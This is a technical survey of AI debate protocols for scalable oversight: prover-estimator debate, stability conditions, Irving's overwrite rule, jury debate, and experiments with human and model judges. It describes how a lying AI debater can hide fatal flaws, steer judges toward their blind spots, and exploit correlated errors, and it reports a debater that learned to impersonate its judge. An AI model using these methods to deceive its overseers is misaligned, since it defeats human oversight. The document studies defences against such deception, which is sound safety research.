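Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that has written a social-science paper. Alice defends the claim that one of the paper's statistical assumptions is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. If there are 99 such papers and Alice says that 66 meet this condition, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66 for her claim of a majority to be false, because a majority is 50. One mistake could reverse the conclusion if she had named only 50 papers, or if the rule required all sub-claims to hold.

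The rule makes a large difference when the judge errs at random. A judge who is wrong 10% of the time almost never accepts a sound argument with about 100 necessary steps. But if the same judge checks all 99 papers and goes with the majority verdict, and 66 of them do support the assumption, the conclusion is wrong less than once in 10,000 attempts.

A majority rule also makes lies easier to find, because it takes more false sub-claims to support a false conclusion. The table shows how many of the sub-claims Alice calls true must be false if her conclusion is false.

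| Rule for 99 sub-claims | Alice says these are true | At least this many are false | Chance that a random one of them is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must hold | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Most must hold | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Most must hold | 55 | 6 | 11% |
| Most must hold | 66 | 17 | 26% |
| Most must hold | 80 | 31 | 39% |
| Most must hold | 99 | 50 | 51% |

Alice can't choose the majority rule just because it is more forgiving. A mathematical proof can be invalid even if two thirds of its lines are correct. The majority rule suits questions where many pieces of evidence bear on the same point, such as whether a program works, judged by a large set of tests.

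### Prover-estimator debate

*Debate update* reported in 2020 that, in experiments with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often make arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Because of this obfuscated-arguments problem, an honest opponent may know an argument is wrong without being able to say where.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with prime numbers. Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that it isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. Suppose Alice divides the candidates for the smaller factor into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false, and in an ordinary debate Bob could only guess which.

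In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. He estimates probabilities, and Alice has to show that they are wrong.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the answers to the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other. The protocol draws a set of answers from these probabilities and applies the aggregation rule. Alice gains points if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
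4. Alice chooses a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. At the bottom, the judge rules on the last sub-claim. Alice gains or loses points according to how far Bob's probability was from the ruling and whether she named the right direction.

In the example, Bob can say that the number is certainly not prime and that exactly one range contains a factor, with a 1% chance for each range. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing at step 3. Whichever range she chooses probably contains no factor, so Bob's estimate of 99% for her sub-claim is only one percentage point too low. If she splits that range into 100 smaller ones, his estimate will typically be off by 0.01 percentage points. Alice therefore earns almost nothing for her false claim, even though Bob never finds the factor.

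The paper proves that Bob, with computing effort comparable to Alice's, can always produce estimates that she can't, on average, tell from the truth. However, the bound on his effort grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per split. Ten sub-claims contribute a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion, so the proof is useful only for splits into a few sub-claims.

### What happens to unstable arguments

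Bob could use the same estimates against a true claim. If the number were prime, he could still insist that one of the 100 ranges contained a factor and give each a 1% chance. Alice would know he was wrong, but whichever range she chose, she could show only that his estimate was off by one percentage point. The protocol can't distinguish this case from the one where she is lying, so it rejects her argument in both.

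The stability condition excludes such arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, when Bob's probability for each sub-claim is off by at most ε, the probability of its conclusion is off by at most ρε. In the prime-number argument, errors of one percentage point can move the conclusion from certain to impossible, so ρ is 100. For the 66 papers out of 99, ρ is about 4. To deny a true conclusion outright while keeping his estimates consistent, Bob must be about 25 points off on at least one paper, and Alice can direct the debate to that paper.

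If that paper's sub-claim rests on a similar majority, Bob can hide the 25-point error behind errors of about 6 points one level down and about 1.6 points two levels down. The protocol compensates by making a point at each level worth ρ times as much as a point at the level above.

If an honest Alice has a stable argument whose sub-claims she can answer correctly, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average whatever Bob does, where d is the depth. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/256 of the scale used for the judge's final ruling. If every argument she can find is unstable, the protocol may reject a true claim, which weakens completeness, but Bob can still defeat false claims. Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, and training should push her towards it because unstable ones tend to lose.

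The paper's definition of stability was corrected in July 2026. The first version limited changes in conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a sub-claim is true given the answers to earlier ones. The revision limits changes in each sub-claim's overall probability instead. For example, if exactly one of 100 sub-claims is false and nobody knows which, each has a 1% chance of being false overall, but the last is certainly false if the first 99 are true. Three co-authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found the error, which affected the main theorem.

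The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still decide some of them wrongly. It also assumes that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob adapts to it. The paper therefore recommends updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice.

### Objecting to a fragile argument

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, in which Bob no longer estimates probabilities. At each level, the debate goes as follows.

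1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and answers each one. Under the agreed aggregation rule, her answers must support the claim, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

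At the last step, the judge answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's. Bob only needs to understand the argument's structure well enough to see which errors could reverse its conclusion, even if he doesn't know which sub-claims are false.

But the judge must also confirm that correct answers to the sub-claims would settle the claim. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify this and that the protocol rejects any split into sub-claims that is too hard to verify, even if the split is valid.

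### Fractional block sensitivity

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity. A block is a set of sub-claims. It is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them at once would reverse the conclusion. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, so that for every sub-claim, the blocks containing it have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this allows:

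ρ = max Σ w_B, where Σ w_B over the blocks containing i is at most 1 for every sub-claim i

Roughly, ρ counts the separate ways to overturn the conclusion, with overlapping ways counted as fractions. If the conclusion requires all 99 sub-claims to hold and Alice says they do, each sub-claim is a sensitive block by itself. These blocks don't overlap, so each can have a weight of 1, and ρ is 99.

For the majority of 66 out of 99, every sensitive block must include at least 17 of the 66 sub-claims that Alice calls true. Add up, over those 66, the weights of the blocks that contain each one. The sum is at most 66, because each sub-claim contributes at most 1. But it counts every block at least 17 times, so the total weight of the blocks is at most 66/17, or 3.88. Spreading the weight evenly over all blocks of exactly 17 reaches this limit. With a very large number of papers, a sixth of all sub-claims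 must be false out of the two thirds that Alice calls true, which gives

ρ = (2/3) / (1/6) = 4

Bob can also calculate ρ in a second way, which gives him a rule for choosing a sub-claim. He gives each sub-claim a weight t_i so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and he keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible. By a standard theorem, linear programming duality, this smallest sum equals ρ. For the 99 papers, he gives a weight of 1/17 to each of the 66 that Alice says support her and 0 to the rest. He then draws each sub-claim with probability t_i/ρ, so each of the 66 papers is equally likely.

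Sensitivity depends on Alice's answers as well as on the rule. If all sub-claims must hold and Alice says the claim is false because one particular sub-claim fails, only that answer affects the conclusion. Then ρ is 1, and Bob knows which answer to check.

### Why Bob catches a lie with probability at least ρ^(−d)

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong and her split passes both checks. Correcting all her wrong answers to the sub-claims at once would flip her conclusion to the true one. Her wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. All the weights add up to at most ρ, so Bob draws one of the wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ.

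Alice then has to defend another wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After d levels, she is still defending a wrong answer with probability at least ρ^(−d), unless she has already lost. The judge's answer then contradicts hers. The proof allows any set of wrong answers, whether they are independent or all have the same cause.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance, or about 1.6%, of catching a lie in each run. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so a single loss exposes a lie. After 191 runs, Bob has at least a 95% chance of having caught a lie. If each split has 99 sub-claims, the whole tree has about 970,000 leaves, so 191 judgments are far fewer than checking every leaf would take. If every split required all its sub-claims to hold, Bob might catch a lie only once in 970,000 runs.

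A few wide splits work better than many narrow ones. If each split has nine sub-claims and Alice says that six are true, ρ is 3. Covering about 530,000 leaves then takes six levels, and the chance of catching a lie is at least 1 in 729. But a wide split may be harder for people to verify.

This protocol also gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other debater does.

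### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound on the total number of questions that Bob and the judge must ask the oracle. For a single split, suppose they ask m questions about the 66 papers. In one case, all 66 sub-claims are true. In another, the 17 they are least likely to ask about are false, which makes the conclusion false too.

They ask about one of those 17 with probability at most 17m/66, which is m/ρ. If they don't, they see the same answers in both worlds and reach the same verdict, which must be wrong in one of them. Talking to Alice doesn't help, because she can behave the same way in both worlds. Building a tree from such splits reduces the chance of noticing a difference to at most m/ρ^d.

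To be right at least 95% of the time in both worlds, Bob and the judge must therefore ask at least 0.9·ρ^d questions. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 58, about a third of the 191 the protocol uses. The bound requires each leaf to have a different question, because if all the leaves had the same one, a single answer would settle everything.

Bob could lead the judge straight to a false leaf, so that a single human judgment would be enough, but only if he had first worked out the answers to the whole tree's 970,000 leaves. The bound limits Bob's search as well as the judge's work.

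The proof treats human judgment as a black box. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could describe human judgment exactly enough to use classical interactive proofs instead, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption about it would allow a better protocol.

### Adding errors by the judge

Li and colleagues assume a fixed oracle, so their results say nothing about a judge who sometimes gets the final step wrong. The calculations here extend their bound to a judge who errs at random with probability e, and they are not in the paper. An honest Alice now loses a run with probability e. A lying Alice loses if Bob reaches a false leaf and the judge recognizes it, or if he reaches a true leaf and the judge wrongly rejects it. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, her chance of losing is at least

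(1/64)(1−e) + (63/64)e

| Judge's error on the final step | Honest Alice loses a run | Lying Alice loses a run at least |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 2% | 3.5% |
| 2% per vote, majority of five | 0.008% | 1.6% |

With a 2% error rate, a loss no longer reliably shows that Alice lied. More than half of the lying Alice's guaranteed losses now come from the judge rejecting something true. If a single loss in 191 runs still counted as proof of a lie, an honest Alice would avoid being judged a liar only 2% of the time.

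Five independent votes on the final step reduce the judge's error to under 0.01%, and an honest Alice then survives all 191 runs 98.5% of the time. This takes 955 judgments, most of them unnecessary because a mistaken pass does little harm when Bob has many more chances to catch the lie. If the judge asks for the other four votes only when the first goes against Alice, about 210 judgments are enough for the same 95% chance of catching a lie.

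Another option is to keep one vote per run and count the losses. Telling a 2% loss rate from a 3.5% one takes roughly 1,260 runs if the chance of mistaking either rate for the other is to stay near 5%. It also requires knowing the judge's error rate accurately. If the judge erred 3.5% of the time on the steps of a true argument, an honest Alice would lose as often as a dishonest one.

The protocol works without counting only if the judge's error on the final step is far below ρ^(−d). Each extra level divides the chance of catching a lie by four. Going from five votes to seven divides the judge's error by about 15, so a few extra votes keep the error small enough. Depth adds more work through the number of runs, which also quadruples with each level.

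These votes correct only random errors. Stability gives some protection against systematic ones, because a lying Alice in the three-level tree of 99-way splits needs at least 17³, or 4,913, false leaves. To be sure of escaping detection, she needs the judge to accept all of them, whereas one would be enough in a tree where all sub-claims must hold. But a single misconception could lead the judge to accept thousands of similar false leaves.

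### Stable computations without a second debater

*How to Avoid Debate* uses a related condition, ε-robustness, to check a single prover. The outcome must stay the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed. The prover supplies a record of the questions and answers, and the verifier asks the oracle a random sample of the questions. A false outcome requires more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers to be wrong, so each check has more than an ε chance of finding a wrong one. With ε = 1%, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of exposing a false outcome.

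The full protocol must stop the prover from changing the record during the review. This is hardest when earlier answers determine later questions, because the prover could invent different earlier answers to justify whatever the verifier asks about. So the prover first sends checksums, short summaries that commit it to one record. The protocol needs more human judgments as the levels of dependent questions increase. A version that is secure only against provers with realistic computing power avoids this growth.

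Some such condition is necessary because, according to the paper, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover system of this kind works for every computation that consults an oracle. If the outcome depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

Li and colleagues show that robustness is a special case of low sensitivity in which every answer gets the same weight. For the two-thirds majority, checking one sub-claim drawn from all of them finds a wrong one with probability at least 1/6. Bob's chance is 1/4, because he skips the sub-claims that Alice already calls false. Over three levels, these probabilities fall to 1/216 and 1/64.

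Random judge errors cause the same difficulty here as in debate. A judge who errs 2% of the time would disagree with an honest prover on about six of 300 checks, so the verifier could not treat one disagreement as proof of a lie. The paper suggests making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people.

### Evidence that only looks independent

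The first version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* also relied on redundancy. It included a theorem on making an unstable argument stable by replacing each human judgment with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence. Each piece had to be very likely to give the right answer whatever the others showed. According to the paper, asking the judge more questions cannot verify this independence, because it depends on how the evidence came about. The 2026 revision omits the theorem, but redundancy is still an obvious way to make an argument stable.

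*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an online note by an independent researcher, examines cases where the evidence is not independent. Suppose Alice cites 11 studies, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than once in a billion cases. But if all 11 use the same survey, and the survey is faulty 1% of the time, the majority is wrong 1% of the time too. Adding more studies based on that survey would not lower the error rate. A judge who examined any one study would find the same 1% error rate in both cases, so checking studies individually can't reveal that they share a source of error.

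The note also limits the damage when somebody knows the error rate ε of each piece of evidence and the correlation r between their errors. With a very large number of pieces, Cantelli's inequality implies that the majority is wrong with probability at most

rε(1−ε) / (rε(1−ε) + (½−ε)²)

For ε = 1% and r = 0.01, this is about 0.04%, and gathering more evidence doesn't lower it. As with panels of judges, a small correlation limits how much extra votes help.

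A shared fault that makes each study wrong slightly more than half the time can do more damage than one that always makes them wrong, which the note calls the worst case. The less consistent fault can be present in almost 2% of cases without raising the error rate per study above 1%. With enough studies, the majority is wrong nearly every time this fault is present, so the overall error rate is almost twice as high as in the note's case. The note's basic example is sound, but the note says that no specialist had checked it.

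The note suggests a partial defence, which is to estimate the correlation from past debates with the same prover and distrust majority votes when the resulting bound is too high. A patient adversary could get around this by building up a clean record first, as the note acknowledges. Dishonest provers can also choose which pieces of evidence share a fault, while the auditor has to guess where to look for it.

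In an online comment on a related problem, Irving stresses that Alice must know how to answer the sub-claims correctly. Otherwise, she could rewrite almost any problem in algebraic form and produce plenty of independent evidence she couldn't evaluate. His requirement rules out this trick, but not a shared fault in studies that Alice fully understands.

The proof by Li and colleagues provides a partial answer, because it doesn't require false sub-claims to be independent. If Alice claims that each of the 11 studies is sound, a faulty survey makes all 11 sub-claims false. Bob is then certain to draw a false one, and the debate can continue down to the survey. But if she claims only that each study reports an effect, all 11 sub-claims may be true. The mistake is then in the aggregation rule, which counts 11 reports from one survey as 11 separate reasons to believe in the effect. Sampling sub-claims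 can't expose that mistake, so the judge has to notice it when deciding whether the split is valid.

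## Protocols for systematic errors in unknown places

The protocol by Li and colleagues tolerates wrong answers from Alice but assumes the judge's answers are correct. An argument with a margin for error could also survive a judge's mistakes if their number is limited. In 2019, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* suggested measuring how far a judge can depart from the ideal before the winner changes. In May 2025, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute proposed a protocol for handling judges' systematic errors in the post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

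Earlier theory relies on the procedure that the debaters argue about to handle systematic errors. If the judge always gets certain questions wrong, the procedure has to reach a safe answer by asking different ones. Irving thinks this is a demanding requirement. He starts from a procedure that would be safe if the judge never erred, then assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Nobody has to know which questions the judge gets wrong.

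If designers do know where a judge errs, they may have simpler remedies. For example, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the model MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places. A designer can ask the judge for a verdict with the answers in each order and distrust any verdict that changes.

### The overwrite rule

Before the judge answers anything, Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches one of these questions, he may replace the judge's answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on any such set.

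Suppose Alice claims that a drug relieves migraine. In a debate about the drug, the judge could have to answer 40 yes-or-no questions, all equally likely under μ. With ε = 10%, Bob may overwrite four answers. Five of the questions are about how the drug works, such as whether it reaches the brain, and all five steps must hold. Another 15 are each about whether a particular clinical trial is sound and found a benefit, and most of the trials must pass. The other 20 are about dosage, cost and side effects.

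| Alice's argument | Judge's answers in her favour | After Bob's overwrites | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the drug works (all must hold) | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5, after only one | Fails |
| Clinical trials (most must hold) | 11 of 15 | 7 of 15 | Fails |
| Clinical trials (most must hold) | 12 of 15 | 8 of 15 | Survives |
| Clinical trials (most must hold) | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 | Survives |

The rule protects against false claims because Bob can undo the judge's mistakes. Suppose the drug doesn't work, and only six of 15 trials are sound and favourable. The judge also accepts four trials in which the patients knew who was getting the drug, because the judge never sees this as a flaw. Alice then has ten trials and would win an ordinary debate, however often the judge reconsidered. Bob overwrites those four answers, which leaves her with six. In this case he doesn't need to know which answers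 are wrong, because overwriting any four of the ten that favour her has the same effect.

The drawback is that true claims lose more often. Suppose the drug works and 13 trials support it, but the judge wrongly dismisses four of them. Alice has nine left, and Bob's overwrites reduce that to five, so she loses. To be sure of winning, a true claim needs an argument that survives twice the assumed number of errors, because the judge's mistakes and Bob's overwrites can each reach that number. Here that means eight errors, so Alice would need at least 17 trials, all sound and favourable.

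### Which questions the limit refers to

The rule is incomplete without a choice of the distribution μ. Irving distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. A judge who is nearly always right on the natural distribution may be nearly always wrong on the induced one, because debaters can steer towards questions the judge gets wrong.

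A judge's natural error rate, ε, may be a poor guide to its error rate in debates. If no question comes up in debates more than c times as often as it does naturally, the judge's error rate in debates is at most cε. With ε = 0.1%, that limit is 1% if c is 10, but if c is 1,000 the judge could be wrong every time. Debaters could easily exceed such a ratio by raising questions that hardly anyone is otherwise asked, such as whether line 40,000 of a particular proof follows from line 39,999.

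Irving concludes that a low error rate on natural questions is not enough for safety, which is true of an ordinary debate. Under the overwrite rule, however, the mismatch between natural questions and those in the debate damages completeness instead of soundness. If μ is the natural distribution, very unusual questions use up almost none of Bob's allowance, so he can overwrite the answers to all of them. An honest Bob who recognizes the judge's mistakes can still correct every one, because together they fit within his allowance. But Alice can't win with an argument that depends on unusual questions, even if the judge would answer them correctly.

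Using the induced distribution avoids this, and designers can always sample from it by running the trained debaters. But the judge's error rate on those questions is still an assumption, and it can change as the debaters learn. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, for example, Alice learned to impersonate the judge during training, so the error rate on her earliest solutions would have been a poor estimate of the rate on later ones. Designers would have to keep measuring ε during training, and if it rose, they would need arguments with a larger margin.

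### A saved copy of Bob

Bob's set is too large to write down. With 100-bit questions, he would have to mark each of about 10³⁰ questions as rejected or left alone. Irving suggests borrowing from cross-examination by letting the protocol ask a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, about any single question.

1. The debate starts with a claim, and the protocol saves Bob's state as Cliff.
2. To find out whether a question is in Bob's set, the protocol asks Cliff whether he rejects it, then resets him to the saved state.
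3. The protocol draws questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject more than a fraction ε of them.
4. Alice and Bob debate the claim, and Bob may set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

The resets keep Cliff consistent. If he could remember earlier questions, he might reject very few during the check and many more during the debate. The check is easy to run because it needs no human judgments. Distinguishing a 1% rejection rate from a 2% rate takes about 1,550 questions, with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other.

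Alice and Bob both continue from the state in which Cliff was saved, so they can predict which questions he will reject. This helps an honest Alice if, for example, she has five arguments, each a chain of necessary steps, no two of which share a question. With four overwrites, Bob can break only four of them, and Alice can use the fifth. If she had to choose a chain before Bob picked the questions to overwrite, he could always break it.

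The difficulty is that Cliff must work out a lot in advance. Irving considers building him up gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but doesn't know how, because different branches can depend on the same question. For example, one clinical trial may be evidence both that the drug works and that it is safe. If Bob gave each branch two of his four overwrites, he might reject the trial in one branch and rely on it in the other.

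The guarantee also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Realistic debaters could use only sets of questions they can describe efficiently. Irving suspects that something meaningful would still hold, but he isn't confident.

In a comment on the post, Roger Dearnaley argues that theories of oversight need a much richer account of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and some of these conditions push their errors in a predictable direction. The overwrite rule treats an answer as depending only on the question. If a debater flatters the judge first, the judge may wrongly answer a question they would otherwise get right, and Cliff, who sees only the question, would have no reason to reject that question.

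### Can anyone measure ε?

Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify. Wei Dai objected in the comments that many of the questions a judge would have to answer have no known correct answers to compare with the judge's. Without known answers, it is unclear how anyone could measure ε.

Irving replied that more resources sometimes produce more accurate answers. Designers could give a sample of questions to a team with more expertise and time, then compare its answers with the judge's. This requires knowing μ, which he concedes is hard. Alternatively, they could raise ε until the protocol can no longer do useful work, then lower it slightly.

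The comparison misses any error that the team shares with the judge. Suppose the judge is wrong on 5% of questions, and the team corrects three fifths of those errors, repeats the rest and makes no new ones. The team then disagrees with the judge on only 3% of questions. Bob's allowance would be too small to cover all the judge's errors, and those left over would be ones that even experts make. Some disagreements may also not be errors. If experts apply different standards, as mathematicians seem to do with some proofs, a team's answer depends on who is on it.

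Establishing a low ε takes many questions, even if the team makes no mistakes. If the judge and the team agree on 300 randomly drawn questions, designers can be 95% confident that the judge errs on at most 1% of the full set of questions. Showing that ε is below 0.1% would take about 3,000.

Irving's alternative needs no correct answers, but it shows only how strict the protocol can be while still doing useful work, which may not be strict enough. For example, if the judge errs on 5% of questions but useful work stops when ε exceeds 3%, designers would choose an ε too low to guarantee soundness. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing", though he expects designers to need it for many safety settings.

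### When a claim depends on few questions

Dai also asked which kinds of claims have arguments that survive an ε-fraction of errors. He replaced the human judge with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and made all programs equally likely under μ. Alice claims that a certain program stops, though she can't prove it herself. The oracle's answers that bear on her program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overwrite all of them. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was to human judgment.

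The numbers support his worry. There are about a billion programs 30 bits long, so with ε = 0.1% Bob may overwrite about a million answers. If Alice's argument uses 1,000 related programs, Bob can overwrite the answers for all of them using less than a thousandth of his allowance.

The same thing can happen with human judges. If the questions relevant to a claim make up a share s of μ, Bob can overwrite a fraction ε/s of their answers, or all of them if s is no larger than ε. In the migraine example, the 15 trials were over a third of the 40 questions, so he could overwrite only 27% of those 15. If μ covered a million medical questions, he could overwrite all 15 and still have nearly 100,000 overwrites left. The argument about the trials worked only because μ was limited to questions about one drug.

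Irving's reply addressed only the objection about measuring ε. Applying the limit separately to each debate is one way to deal with the other objection, because Bob could then overwrite only a few of the answers in each debate, however narrow the claim. *How to Avoid Debate* does something similar for a single prover, since its robustness condition refers to the answers used in one computation. But a per-debate limit requires a much stronger assumption about the judge, who must now be right about nearly all the questions on every topic. A judge who errs on 1% of questions overall may be wrong about most questions on one unfamiliar subject.

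A second remedy is to make Bob choose his set before he sees the claim. Dai assumed that Bob chooses afterwards, as in the version with Cliff. Choosing earlier need not hurt an honest Bob, because the judge's errors are the same whatever the claim. But a dishonest Bob could no longer use his whole allowance on one claim. Suppose there are many separate topics with equal numbers of questions, and the majority of answers on a topic decides every claim about it. To defeat a claim that every answer supports, Bob must overwrite half the answers on that topic, so with ε = 1% he can do this to at most 2% of topics.

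The debater could still pick the topics that matter most. Training might also reward him for attacking a few common topics instead of correcting the judge's errors, if those attacks won more debates.

### Debate by jury

Irving's rule works around the judge's systematic errors without making them rarer. Voudouris proposed debate-by-jury, in which several people judge each debate, as a partial remedy for steering. Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue for diverse juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026).

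The steering calculation shows why diversity helps. Suppose a lying Alice has 500 places to put a flaw, and each juror has a fixed 1% of steps that they always get wrong. To fool a jury, she needs a step that most of the jurors get wrong. The table shows how her chance of finding one varies with the overlap between the jurors' blind spots, assuming that all jurors share some of their blind spots and the rest fall independently.

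| Share of blind spots that all jurors have in common | 1 juror | 3 jurors | 5 jurors | 11 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 14% | 0.5% | almost 0 |
| One tenth | 99% | 46% | 40% | 39% |
| One half | 99% | 92% | 92% | 92% |

Five jurors with independent blind spots protect almost completely against steering. If they share even a tenth of their blind spots, Alice still succeeds 40% of the time, and adding six more jurors hardly helps. The jury with shared blind spots would still look excellent on randomly chosen steps, where its majority would be wrong only about once in 1,000.

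*Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors and systematic biases can reduce or even reverse the advantage of a majority vote. A debater who chooses which step the judges check can exploit both. If Alice ends the debate on a believable but invalid inference, a jury may be more likely than a single judge to accept it.

A protocol could also combine juries with the overwrite rule. In the migraine example, suppose the majority of a diverse jury is wrong on at most two of the 40 questions. Bob would then need two overwrites instead of four, and Alice could win with ten favourable trials instead of 12.

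### Tests of juries

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested the jury proposal in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

When Carro and colleagues combined judges' verdicts into group votes, the majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Most of this gain came from the debate, since individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time afterwards. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 67% of the time. Weighting votes by the judges' confidence gave 65.3%, but the experiment was too small to tell these methods apart. Discussing the debate in groups didn't help either, as individual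 accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after.

Carro and colleagues tested the effect of a shared bias by telling copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief. When most of a panel held the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error. Increasing the panel from three jurors to seven made no significant difference.

Discussion can also make errors more alike. In panels of three copies of the same model, jurors in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for the majority. When Carro and colleagues required the panel to agree, its accuracy dropped from 49% to 44%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in seven-juror panels that mixed different models, but lowered it from 51% to 48% in panels of identical copies.

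The jurors in the mixed panels differed in both model and assigned persona, so either difference could explain the benefit. Carro and colleagues didn't test mixed panels that voted without discussion, the setup closest to the calculation above. The debaters argued for assigned statements and could not search for claims on which the jury was weak. The results therefore describe a jury's average performance, but the argument that juries protect against steering depends on their worst-case performance.

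*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that mixing model families was not enough to make the judges' errors independent, as with Kohli's panels. All the judges received the same prompt, and shared instructions could have a similar effect in a human jury.

### Other ways to reach a verdict

A majority vote can also discard a correct warning. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested panels of three models on claims with conflicting evidence. In one version, judges could say that the evidence conflicted, but the panel still sometimes wrongly took a side. Of the 27 such rulings examined, 14 were unanimous. In the other 13, two judges outvoted one that had declined to take a side.

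Requiring a unanimous jury to pass a step would prevent the second kind of error, but it would give a dishonest challenger more chances. Suppose each of five jurors wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, independently of the others. A sound argument of 100 steps then has about a 0.1% chance of containing a step that the jury would reject under majority voting, and about a 99% chance if the jury must be unanimous to pass a step.

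A protocol could also change how each judge reaches a verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) suggests asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they choose a winner. It notes that checklists and similar methods have reduced variation between judges in other settings, but that their use in AI debate needs further testing. Less variation would reduce random errors but not necessarily systematic ones. If a checklist omits something important, every judge who follows it may miss the same flaw.

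*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) moves further away from debate because debate rewards models for persuading the judge. It proposes that models resolve their disagreements collaboratively. This could weaken the incentive to exploit the judge's errors, but it would also give an honest Bob less incentive to expose Alice's errors.

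## What experiments with human judges of debates show

In the experiments with human judges, each judge follows a whole debate and then chooses between two answers, one of which the researchers know to be right. The error rates are therefore per verdict, not per step. Accepting a flawed step can lead a judge to the wrong answer, but so can an earlier belief, an unlucky guess, or both debaters' failure to mention the decisive evidence.

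Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Researchers usually assign the adviser the right answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted the adviser would do no better than one who guessed.

### Early experiments with hidden texts

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two experiments in 2022 in which the debaters and judges were all human and the questions tested understanding of long texts. Neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to a summary by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

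In a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success with language models as debaters in 2024. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) cites an accuracy of up to 88% for the human judges in Khan's experiment.

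Hiding the text gives the debaters an advantage over the judge, as an advanced AI system would have over a person. This advantage is unusual, though, because the judge could answer many of the questions by reading the text. Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges in their 2024 experiments. When the judges could not see the text, all but the weakest did better with a debate than without one. Every judge did better still when it could read the text. When judges and debaters had the same information, judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate compared with answering directly.

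An accuracy of 88% therefore partly measures how well the debaters passed on information that the judge lacked. Some of the remaining errors may have little to do with the judge's reasoning, as in Ought's experiment, where judges drew sensible conclusions from misleading quotes.

### Accuracy with two debaters and with one adviser

In two later studies, judges answered the question both before and after the debate, which separates what they learned from what they already believed.

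Rahman and colleagues used 121 claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones at blocking viral aerosols. They selected 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. In the debates, one copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another that it was false. They argued over three rounds, citing scientific sources, and the judge could question them. In other sessions, a single copy argued for one answer.

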